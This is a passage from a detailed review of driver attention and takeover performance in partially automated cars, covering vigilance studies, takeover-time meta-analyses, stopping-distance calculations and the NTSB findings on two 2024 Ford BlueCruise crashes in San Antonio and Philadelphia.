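McWilliams and Ward, however, found that drivers often rate their workload lower after automated driving than after manual driving. The findings may differ because Greenlee's participants had to judge a car every few seconds, whereas most drivers of a Level 2 car are not given specific things to inspect. Drivers who find the trip relaxing may be the ones who check less.

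Long drives also tire people who steer for themselves, so a decline under automation doesn't show that automation caused it. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compared automated and manual driving using the same kind of task. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), detections fell in both modes, but only the automated drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing no decline in manual driving. Both accounts agree that automation made the decline worse, which is stronger evidence against automation than the size of the decline in any single group.

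### Rare hazards are easier to miss

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they have not been watching for long. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), people who briefly viewed road scenes missed hazards more often when few of the scenes contained one.

Signal detection theory explains why this can happen to someone whose eyesight and effort haven't changed. Any glimpse of the road gives uncertain evidence. If hazards are common, a vague dark shape probably is one, but if they are rare, the same shape is probably a shadow. Let p be the share of scenes with a hazard, and let R be how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the standard model, the person who keeps the total harm lowest responds only when the evidence exceeds a threshold

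c = ln[(1 − p) / (pR)] / d′

where c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between a typical harmless scene and a typical hazard. A larger c means that the person demands stronger evidence. The table gives the results for a sensitivity of 2.93, the starting value in the earlier example.

| Scenes with a hazard | Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Hazards missed | False alarms |
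|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 7% | 7% |
| 1% | Equal | 54% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 20 times worse | 18% | 2% |

When hazards become rare, the share a person misses rises from 7% to 54%, even though the person sees as well as before. Responding this way is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Someone who keeps in mind how bad a miss would be should respond more readily and miss fewer of them, though still a larger share than when hazards are common.

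A driver approaching a stalled car gets more than one brief glimpse of it. As its image grows, the evidence that it is there becomes too strong to reasonably doubt. On a highway, the rarity of such hazards may therefore lead to late responses more than complete misses. At 75 mph, a driver who waits another half second to be sure gets about 17 metres closer to the stalled car.

### How unlike a highway the experiments are

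The 60 drivers met a dangerous car every 38 seconds in the fast condition and every 75 seconds in the slow one. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of an automated vehicle on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to three and a half hours at 70 mph. At the hypothetical rate of one important failure per 1,000 trips, a driver would need about 32,000 trips to meet as many hazards as drivers in the slow condition met in 40 minutes.

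Because of the prevalence effect, this difference could make real drivers perform worse than the experiment suggests, but other differences could make them perform better. Participants had a third of a second, in fog, to notice that a car was 38 centimetres too far forward, while a vehicle stalled across a lane may be in view for four seconds or more. Participants also risked nothing by missing a car.

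Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies people and machines, has argued that artificial laboratory displays partly cause the vigilance decrement. In an experiment he ran with Szalma, Schmidt and Teo, people looked for targets while moving through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their performance did not decline. Greenlee and colleagues replied that their own simulator also moved people through a three-dimensional scene, but performance still declined.

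Their answer shows that moving scenery does not prevent the decrement, but it doesn't resolve Hancock's objection. Pressing a button for one kind of parked car among hundreds is more like watching Mackworth's clock than everyday driving. Cabrall (2016) compared published experiments on driving vigilance with the classic ones and found little overlap between the tasks. The instructions and conditions also differed greatly between simulator and on-road experiments.

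A large advantage of simulators is that researchers know about every hazard and can count the ones drivers miss. They can also present identical hazards to people driving manually and people using automation, so a difference between the two groups is good evidence about automation. However, the percentage of hazards that people miss in a simulator is a poor estimate of the percentage they would miss on a highway.

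### Brain activity on real highways

Studies on real roads have been more reassuring. McDonnell and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to measure 71 people as they drove four Level 2 models on highways. Theta activity at the front of the head (4 to 8 cycles per second) tends to increase with mental effort, while alpha activity towards the back (8 to 12 cycles per second) tends to increase when a person is less engaged with what they see. Neither differed between manual and automated driving.

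These drivers were all new to the technology, so they may have watched it closely out of curiosity or nerves. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed data from the same project, reports that a member of the research team also sat in the car. Each drive lasted at least 18 minutes, long enough for much of the usual decline in attention to appear.

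A bigger problem is that the drivers wore a small device that vibrated every three to five seconds, and they had to press a switch each time. Responding 12 to 20 times a minute kept them busy, so the measuring itself may have helped keep them alert.

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, addressed the problem of novelty by testing drivers before they took the cars home and again after six to eight weeks of use. The drivers were the thirty Salt Lake City commuters whose texting and other activities Cooper and colleagues had filmed. Theta and alpha activity still did not differ between automated and manual driving in either session.

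The lack of a difference in theta activity is more informative than the lack of a difference in alpha activity. Alpha was about four times as high when the participants closed their eyes as when they drove, so it responds strongly to extremes. But it did not differ reliably between driving on a highway and sitting in a parked car answering the vibrations, so it could easily miss a slight drop in a driver's attention. Theta did differ between those two situations.

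The meaning of alpha activity is also uncertain. In *Neural signatures of engagement in driving*, Li, Kambara and Koike (2025) recorded people driving by hand in a simulator and then watching a replay of the same drive. Alpha activity at the back of the head was higher during the driving. If it simply measured disengagement, it should have been higher during the replay. Li and colleagues suggest that the brain was filtering out what it didn't need while people drove.

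EEG does show a difference on longer, duller drives. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people spend an hour driving a simulator by hand and another hour supervising automation. Under automation, alpha and theta activity were higher and participants' eyes were closed for more of the time. All three measures also rose over the hour in both modes. Li's result is a reason to interpret the alpha increase cautiously, but closing eyes are a plain sign of fatigue. Participants may have let themselves get sleepier than they would on a road, where sleepiness could kill them. The highway drives may also have been too short, or had too much vibration, for the same fatigue to appear.

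### What a slow response means

The on-road researchers also used the vibrating device to measure how long drivers took to press the switch. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly with the automation on. The table shows their average response times on I-15, a straight and busy highway, and I-80, a winding mountain road.

| Highway and mode | Before the weeks of practice | Afterwards |
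|---|---|---|
| I-15, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| I-15, automated | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| I-80, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| I-80, automated | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Strayer and colleagues concluded that drivers paid more attention to the road when the automation was on, which left less attention for the vibrations. After the weeks of practice, the gap between the two modes shrank from 45 to 20 milliseconds on I-15 but hardly changed on I-80. By the same reasoning, familiarity had made drivers less attentive on I-15, the easier highway.

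In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues used the same kind of task on real roads and measured performance over eight consecutive periods of each drive. Performance declined more over time with the automation on than in manual driving, which they interpreted as a greater loss of vigilance. McDonnell and Strayer worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

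The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the average response time over a drive and the other the change during it. The interpretations are harder to combine. Lost vigilance is the more natural explanation for responses that slow during a drive. If slow responses meant that drivers were concentrating on the road, Biondi's drivers would have concentrated harder and harder as the automated trip went on, which is difficult to believe. But lost vigilance might also explain part of the slower average in the study by Strayer and colleagues, whose drivers could have been either busier or less alert, and the response times alone don't show which.

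The commuters' videos showed no more fatigue or fidgeting with automation than without it. In surveys, however, the same people said that as they got to know the system, they became more comfortable letting their minds wander, which a camera is unlikely to record.

None of these on-road studies measured whether drivers miss the hazards that the automation misses, and studies this small could hardly do so. Thirty people who commute twice a day, five days a week, make about 2,100 trips in seven weeks. If the automation failed in an important way once in 1,000 trips, the study would include about two failures. Researchers would need roughly a hundred failures, or 100,000 trips, to estimate the share that drivers miss, give or take about ten percentage points.

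## How long a driver needs to take back control

A driver whose attention has lapsed can still avoid a stalled vehicle if there is enough time to recover. At 120 km/h (about 75 mph), the car travels 33 metres every second, so a delay of a second or two can determine whether it stops in time. Researchers have measured this delay in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators and most with a warning to the driver.

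### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading a message when the car sounds a takeover request has to notice the sound, look up and work out what is happening on the road. The driver must then choose what to do, move hands and feet to the controls, brake or steer, and then steady the car.

In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) group the steps of taking back control into perception, awareness, decision and action, and note that some may run in parallel. A driver can grab the wheel while still looking for the reason for the alarm, so a hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver knows what to do.

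Their standard simulator test is designed to make the decision difficult. The car is travelling at 100 km/h when it sounds a request to take over, and in most runs an obstacle appears in its lane 221 metres ahead, eight seconds away. The driver may have to move one or two lanes to the left or right. In some runs a faster car is approaching in the next lane, and the driver has to brake and let it pass before moving over. In others the driver's own lane is clear, and the driver should stay in it. A driver who reacts within a second can still respond badly, for example by swerving into the path of the faster car.

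Most studies stop timing well before this process ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This measure excludes the manoeuvre itself and the time needed to steady the car.

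### What a silent failure takes away

When the system fails silently, no alert sounds, so the driver has to notice the hazard by looking at the right part of the road at the right moment. The later steps of taking over can't begin until then. Even a driver who sees a stalled vehicle has not begun to take over if they expect the car to brake for it.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared experiments that tested people both with and without a takeover request. On average, people took 0.58 seconds longer to respond without a request.

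That figure probably understates how much a missing warning delays drivers on a real road. Participants in an experiment expect something to happen, and the published averages leave out anyone who did not respond at all, though on a highway these drivers are the most likely to crash.

A warning can also come too late to be much use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests with two real cars in situations that their steering could not handle. On average, one car's takeover request came 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could look up, understand the problem and steer in half a second.

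### What the average response time means

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to rush. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, also shows that drivers took longer when they had more time, even over shorter periods. On average, drivers took 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds available, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6 and 3.04 when they had 7.

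Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a driver's ability to respond and their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. The mean take-over time of 2.72 seconds therefore depends on the situations researchers chose to test, and a driver who sees an immediate danger can often act sooner.

Comparisons within a study are more informative because they change one thing and hold the rest constant. The table also shows how far a car travels at 120 km/h in the extra time.

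| Condition | Compared with | Extra time | Extra distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | No handheld device | 1.33 s | 44 m |
| First takeover in the experiment | Second takeover | 1.00 s | 33 m |
| No takeover request | Takeover request | 0.58 s | 19 m |
| Visual task with hands free | No other task | 0.29 s | 10 m |
| Request shown only visually* | Request with sound | 1.41 s | 47 m |
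| Eyes closed beforehand* | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s | 40 m |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays the driver far more than looking at a fixed screen does, presumably because the driver has to put the phone down and move an arm to the wheel. Age made no consistent difference. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

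The effect of practice matters most for Level 2. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, which means many recorded responses came from drivers who had already taken over minutes earlier. A driver whose car has a major failure only once in several years has no such recent practice.

Drivers may respond faster on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite records from four vehicle manufacturers of 1,143 takeovers, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond, less than half the mean that Zhang and colleagues found. But these drivers were probably trained testers watching for failures, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter would respond.

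### The slowest drivers

A carmaker that designs for the average response will leave many drivers short of time. Response times are skewed, with most people fairly quick and a long tail of slow responders. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.123 times the median. If response times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, this ratio determines the spread:

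mean / median = exp(σ²/2) = 1.123, so σ ≈ 0.48

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response time. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds. One driver in 20 would take longer than about 5.4 seconds, and one in 100 longer than about 7.4. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the shape of the curve and pools very different experiments. Including the people who never responded would lengthen the tail.

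Takeover times vary even more when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over from a simulated automated car while they were either watching the system or reading a newspaper. The car travelled at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic and issued requests every 30 to 45 seconds, with no hazard ahead. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

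At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so we cannot conclude that someone would take that long to avoid a crash. However, a driver who has not noticed a stalled vehicle would not know to hurry.

Occasional long glances away from the road create a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues cite Horrey and Wickens (2007) for the point that collisions depend more on unusually slow responses than on the average one. Horrey and Wickens used driving simulator data to show that the average length of drivers' glances at a display inside the car can lead to a different conclusion about safety than the longest glances do.

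A short average glance time can therefore hide dangerously long glances. Even if most of a driver's glances at a screen are short enough to be safe, the driver can still crash if a vehicle ahead stops during one long glance.

### Stopping from 120 km/h

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. Before the driver brakes, the car covers its speed v multiplied by the response time t. Braking at a constant rate a then takes a further v²/2a:

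d = vt + v²/2a

At 120 km/h, v is 33.3 m/s. With firm braking of 7 m/s², the second part, the braking distance, is about 79 metres however long the driver takes to respond. The table uses response times of 1.5 seconds for an alert driver, 2.7 seconds for the average in the studies, and 6 seconds for a slow response. It also shows how fast the car would hit a stationary vehicle if the response time began 150 or 100 metres away from it.

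| Response time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Impact speed from 150 m | Impact speed from 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 50 m | 129 m | No impact | 73 km/h |
| 2.7 s | 90 m | 169 m | 59 km/h | 112 km/h |
| 6 s | 200 m | 279 m | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |

Starting 150 metres from the obstacle, the alert driver stops about 20 metres short of it. The average driver brakes hard but still hits it at 59 km/h. The slow driver hits it after four and a half seconds, before touching the brake.

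These distances seem to exceed a camera's range. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues say front cameras recognise signs from about 100 metres away. If a car's camera recognised a stalled vehicle only at that distance and the car then warned its driver, even a driver who responded in 1.5 seconds would brake too late to avoid the crash. Radar reaches further but, as with Ford's system, may not be able to determine which lane a stationary object is in.

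A driver who is already watching the road can respond without waiting for the camera to detect a hazard. On a straight, clear road in daylight, people can often see a stopped vehicle several hundred metres ahead, which leaves enough time for even a slow response. Seeing hazards this early is a large part of what the driver adds to a Level 2 car, but it requires looking at the road before the car gives a warning.

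The road can take this advantage away. On a bend of radius R, with a wall or a bank of trees a distance m to the side of the driver's path, the driver can see roughly

S ≈ √(8Rm)

For a radius of 750 metres and a clearance of 5 metres, the distance is about 173 metres. An average response of 2.7 seconds leaves 4 metres to spare, but a response of 6 seconds is far too slow.

Traffic can shorten the view much more. Suppose a driver is following two seconds, or 67 metres, behind another vehicle when that vehicle swerves around a stalled car 50 metres in front of it. The driver behind first sees the stalled car from about 117 metres. If the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car hits the stalled one at 48 km/h; after 2.7 seconds, it does so at 98 km/h. Changing lanes may avoid the crash, but only if the next lane is free and the driver knows it is.

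An alert driver can compensate by leaving a longer gap. A three-second gap would add another 33 metres, enough to stop in time with a response time of 1.5 seconds. The driver of a Level 2 car can choose the longest following distance before setting off, which helps even if their attention slips later.

### Regaining full control

In most studies, pressing the brake is enough to count as taking back control, but the driver is not yet driving normally. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator experiments to find out how long drivers take to settle after a takeover. Weaving and changes of speed subsided after eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and sweating, which rise with stress, took longer to return to normal.

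Eight to ten seconds of unsteady driving is about three times as long as the average first response, and at 120 km/h a car covers about 270 to 330 metres in that time. The participants drove on a simulated city road, so this time may be different on a motorway.

Other experiments that Gruden and colleagues review give even longer times. When researchers asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt in full control, they took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three studies. In another experiment, more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of the drivers were still outside their lane for over ten seconds of every minute. The measures differ too much to give a single recovery time, because how in control drivers feel may not match how well they are driving.

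The hazard also affects how long the driver's manoeuvre takes. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues had 38 people take control of a simulated car after a spoken request. In some trials a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, and in others a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked a lane. Participants had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory test in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

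The type of hazard mattered more than the task. Drivers' manoeuvres took longer and varied more when they were responding to pedestrians than to the blocked lane. A stationary vehicle stays where it is, so a driver who has seen it has less to predict.

This does not show that distraction is harmless. Azimi and colleagues timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first input to the moment the car was clear of the hazard, so they did not measure any delay in noticing the request or looking up. Neither task required participants to look away from the road or hold anything, and handheld devices caused the largest delays in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is coarse for events that last a few seconds.

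### Level 3 and the duty to give notice

At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the car has to give the driver enough time to take back control. Researchers call this period the time budget. Liang and colleagues divide it into the time the driver needs for a first response and a buffer for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre.

The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take back control. On average across these studies, drivers took 2.65 seconds to make their first response, and the buffer after that was 6 seconds, more than two thirds of the recommended time. Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with a poor understanding of the situation and may be too short for most people in real conditions.

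A request to take back control can come too early. A driver who looks up long before there is anything to see may take the request for a false alarm and go back to reading. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and adjust how much notice it gives. The prediction would have to be accurate for slow drivers in particular, who are the hardest to predict and the most at risk if it is wrong.

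United Nations Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before it begins to stop by itself, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. By the lognormal estimate, more than 99 in 100 drivers who respond to an urgent request would make their first response within ten seconds, but the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took longer.

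If nobody takes over, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 120 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds for the driver and then brakes at that rate travels about 470 metres before it stops.

A stored map can give that much notice of a motorway exit or the end of an approved section, but a camera or radar cannot do so for a car that has just stalled around a bend. A Level 3 car therefore cannot depend on its driver to handle sudden hazards, and the regulation requires it to brake or steer by itself when a collision is imminent. The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over, as Schömig and colleagues note, because a driver who has fallen asleep cannot respond to a request.

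Stopping is safer than driving on with nobody in control, but a Level 3 car that stops in its lane on a fast road could be hit from behind. The next car to arrive may be a Level 2 car that does not brake for it.

Few drivers have bought Level 3 systems. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have each offered one, but only in small numbers or on expensive models. BMW's newer and much cheaper motorway system is only Level 2. Keeping the driver responsible means the carmaker does not have to build a car that can cope alone for ten seconds and then stop safely. It also means the driver must keep watching the road and may have to take over without warning.

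### Showing the driver what the car has missed

A car cannot warn its driver about an object it has not detected, but it can show the objects it has detected so that the driver can spot any it missed. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 48 drivers in a motion simulator, using images projected onto the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a green line marking the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

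Each driver experienced six silent failures on a city route, in which the automation failed without warning. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as roadworks, and three involved hidden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Each time, either the box around the hazard was missing or the green line ran straight through the hazard's location.

Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events in the published totals, or about 15%. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because six events for each of 48 drivers would make 288. The participants had practised on a silent failure beforehand, and the hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for between 8 and 15 seconds.

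The drivers who did take over often did so late. The average takeover lead time, apparently the time left before the collision, was 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 15 metres in that time, just enough to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². At 120 km/h it would travel about 37 metres, less than half the distance it needs to stop. The simulator paused at the driver's first input and counted the takeover as a success, so the experiment does not show how many of these drivers would have avoided the collision.

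In Wang and colleagues' model, the odds of a takeover were roughly one fifteenth as high at night as by day, after allowing for the other factors. Drivers were also much more likely to take over for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones.

Drivers who saw the boxes rated their own awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a questionnaire where scores ran from 2.3 to 7. Drivers with greater awareness were more likely to take over, but the type of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether they did. The experiment had only 12 drivers per display and could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't show whether the boxes prevent crashes.

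Drivers who saw the planned path as well as the boxes were less aware of the situation than those who saw the boxes alone, perhaps because they had more to look at. They also trusted the system most, scoring about 21 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where scores ran from 0 to 91. In a car that may not brake for a stalled vehicle, a display that raises trust more than awareness could make overreliance worse.

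To use the boxes, the driver also has to notice when one is missing, which is harder than noticing a flashing light. A driver looking at the road may spot a pedestrian with no box around them and brake, but one reading a phone will miss both the pedestrian and the lack of a box.

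## What crash investigations and crash counts show

Researchers cannot run an experiment in which an inattentive driver approaches a real stalled car at 75 mph, so evidence about that situation has to come from crash investigations. The two BlueCruise crashes of early 2024 are unusually informative because both cars recorded where their drivers were looking. NTSB investigators combined those recordings with phone records, police video and marks on the road to work out what happened in the last seconds before each crash.

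### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

The driver was a 44-year-old man heading home to Houston at 9:48 p.m. He had bought the Mach-E new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station while BlueCruise held about 75 mph on Interstate 10, where the limit was 70. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, and the weather was clear.

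The distances in this table assume that the car kept to its recorded impact speed of 74.7 mph throughout.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | The car alerts the driver to look at the road |
| 12 s | 400 m | The Honda is in clear view from here on |
| 8 s | 270 m | The car alerts the driver again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | He looks at the screen |
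| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | He looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | 7 to 0 m | Road |

In the last five seconds he looked at the road for one second in total. (Another passage of the NTSB report gives 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to 1.0.) Each alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight, so the investigators estimate that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

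The second alert came early enough for the driver to avoid the crash. A car at this speed needs about 130 metres to stop if the driver responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly, at 7 m/s². A driver who looked up at the alert and kept watching could have taken about four seconds to realise that the Honda was not moving and still stopped short of it.

His first glance at the road in the final five seconds came slightly too late for that. Even so, if he had recognised the danger as soon as he looked up and responded in 1.5 seconds, he would have hit the Honda at about 26 mph. But a 0.4-second glance is probably too short to tell a stationary car from a moving one at 120 metres, since the main clue is how quickly the car's image grows. The road was also nearly empty, so he had no reason to expect a stopped car. In the study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, people missed 57%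 of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one.

Each of his last three looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the most that NHTSA's design guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device. They were dangerous because he hardly looked at the road in between.

Ford's monitoring system did not detect this pattern. It gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. During the last five seconds before the crash, the system classed the San Antonio driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

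Much less is known about what the radar and camera detected, because the module that should have stored their readings recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the crash had cut the module's power, although police video shows the Mach-E's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Emergency braking was switched on, but the system never triggered it. The sensors may have missed the Honda entirely, or the system may have detected it but failed to classify it as a threat. In either case, the cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda because of Ford's 65 mph rule.

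Even late braking would have made the crash much less dangerous. The investigators calculated that a car doing 74 mph that starts braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle hits it at about 39 mph. They cite a study of US crashes in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

The map worked as designed. It was the latest version and correctly marked this part of Interstate 10 as approved for hands-free driving.

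### The driver ahead, and the lights on the Honda

Shortly before, a woman driving a Chevrolet Cruze without cruise control had come up behind the same Honda. She moved into the right-hand lane more quickly than usual, but without jerking the wheel, and then saw the crash in her mirror.

Her estimates of the time between the two events ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The NTSB therefore concluded that the Mach-E was not directly behind her and that her lane change had not suddenly revealed the Honda. The Honda was visible for about 12 seconds. The San Antonio crash thus differs from the test-track experiments in which a vehicle pulled aside to expose an obstacle.

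She remembered no lights on the Honda, and the NTSB repeated this in an early account marked as preliminary. Later evidence suggests otherwise. When police arrived, the Honda's tail lights were on and a hazard light was flashing. A stretched filament in one of its rear bulbs also indicated that the bulb was lit on impact.

The reason the Honda had stopped is unknown, but the investigators thought it might have been the driver's intoxication. The driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication.

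### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E north on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. Both men were out of their cars or getting out when the Mach-E arrived. This car's module did record the crash, but only from two seconds before impact, so the earlier entries come from other systems in the car.

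| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | 77 mph, driver's eyes off the road, BlueCruise not engaged |
| 1 min 26 s | Hands-free mode is on, at 78 mph |
| 26 s | An alert to look at the road, at 71 mph |
| 23 s | Driver's eyes on the road |
| 5 s to impact | Gaze forward throughout, driver classed as attentive with high confidence |
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
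| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| 0.2 s to impact | The system requests a collision warning |
| Impact | 72.4 mph |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The Elantra was then about 64 metres away, slightly nearer than the Genesis, but the system did not report it for another 1.6 seconds. One second before impact, the forward camera stored a picture in which an investigator can make out a car and the shape of a person beside it, but the camera's software still registered no threat.

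The sensors detected the Elantra too late for braking to help much. Even if the car had braked instantly at 8 m/s², it would have slowed by only about 7 mph in 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking also required a confidence of 5, and the system had 0. The investigators think this detection came from the radar alone.

During the last 1.2 seconds, the Mach-E sped up slightly, from 70.7 to 72.3 mph. Adaptive cruise control does this when a slower vehicle moves out of the way and the lane ahead seems clear. The timing is consistent with that explanation, though the NTSB describes the speed as nearly constant and does not draw this conclusion.

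### A drunk driver looking straight ahead

Investigators estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the Pennsylvania standard of 0.08. They based the estimate on a hospital test done three and a half hours after the crash. A later test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but could not show how recently she had used it.

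The driver camera took one picture of her, two seconds before impact. She was sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel, and she was holding a dark rectangular object that looked like a phone in her left hand. To test how the system would classify a driver in this position, investigators had a volunteer sit the same way in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone held above the wheel. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen.

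So she was probably looking at her phone while the car classified her as attentive. However, the investigators could not examine the phone, and its call records show no call or text at the moment of the crash.

The NTSB attributes her inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. It argues that she held the phone where it would not set off an alert, and that she had already received one alert for looking away. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on alcohol. The investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. The car also recorded her eyes off the road in three readings over seven seconds, while she was driving at 77 mph and before she engaged BlueCruise. Someone who looks away that much before switching the system on might well have crashed without it.

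### Speed and the outdated limit

She was driving at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The road curved, so the Elantra would have come into view from about 160 metres away if no traffic had blocked it. The table compares her speed with the speed limit, again assuming braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Time in view | Distance to stop, response of 1.5 s | Distance to stop, response of 2.7 s |
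|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 5.0 s | 120 m | 158 m |
| 45 mph | 7.9 s | 59 m | 83 m |

A driver with an average response from the takeover experiments would have needed all of that view at 71 mph and about half of it at 45 mph.

She may have had much less than 160 metres, because the Genesis was ahead of her. The recording is too short to show when it changed lanes. The NTSB concludes that she had adequate opportunity to respond, and says that an attentive driver at the posted limit of 45 mph would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding the Elantra. That is convincing, but at 71 mph a sober, attentive driver might also have hit it if the Genesis had moved aside late.

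The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. A third driver, in a Toyota Corolla, had noticed the Elantra's hazard lights and was passing safely in the next lane when the impact pushed the wreckage into his car.

The Mach-E's map contained the normal 55 mph limit for this stretch, but that probably didn't cause the crash. Investigators inferred that the driver had chosen the speed herself and that Ford's optional speed-limit function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, was off. The function lets a driver set a speed up to 20 mph above whatever limit the car has identified. If the camera had read the 45 mph signs, the function would have allowed no more than 65 mph, and the car was doing over 70.

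The NTSB's inference depends on the camera having read the signs. If the camera had missed all of them and the car had fallen back on the map, the function would have allowed 75 mph, which is consistent with the speed at impact. The NTSB's inference is more likely, since the signs were clearly visible and stood at four places over the last mile. But nobody can confirm it, because Ford's cars do not record whether the function is on or what limit it has identified.

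### Probable causes and what the NTSB asked of Ford

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on BlueCruise. It said the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane also contributed.

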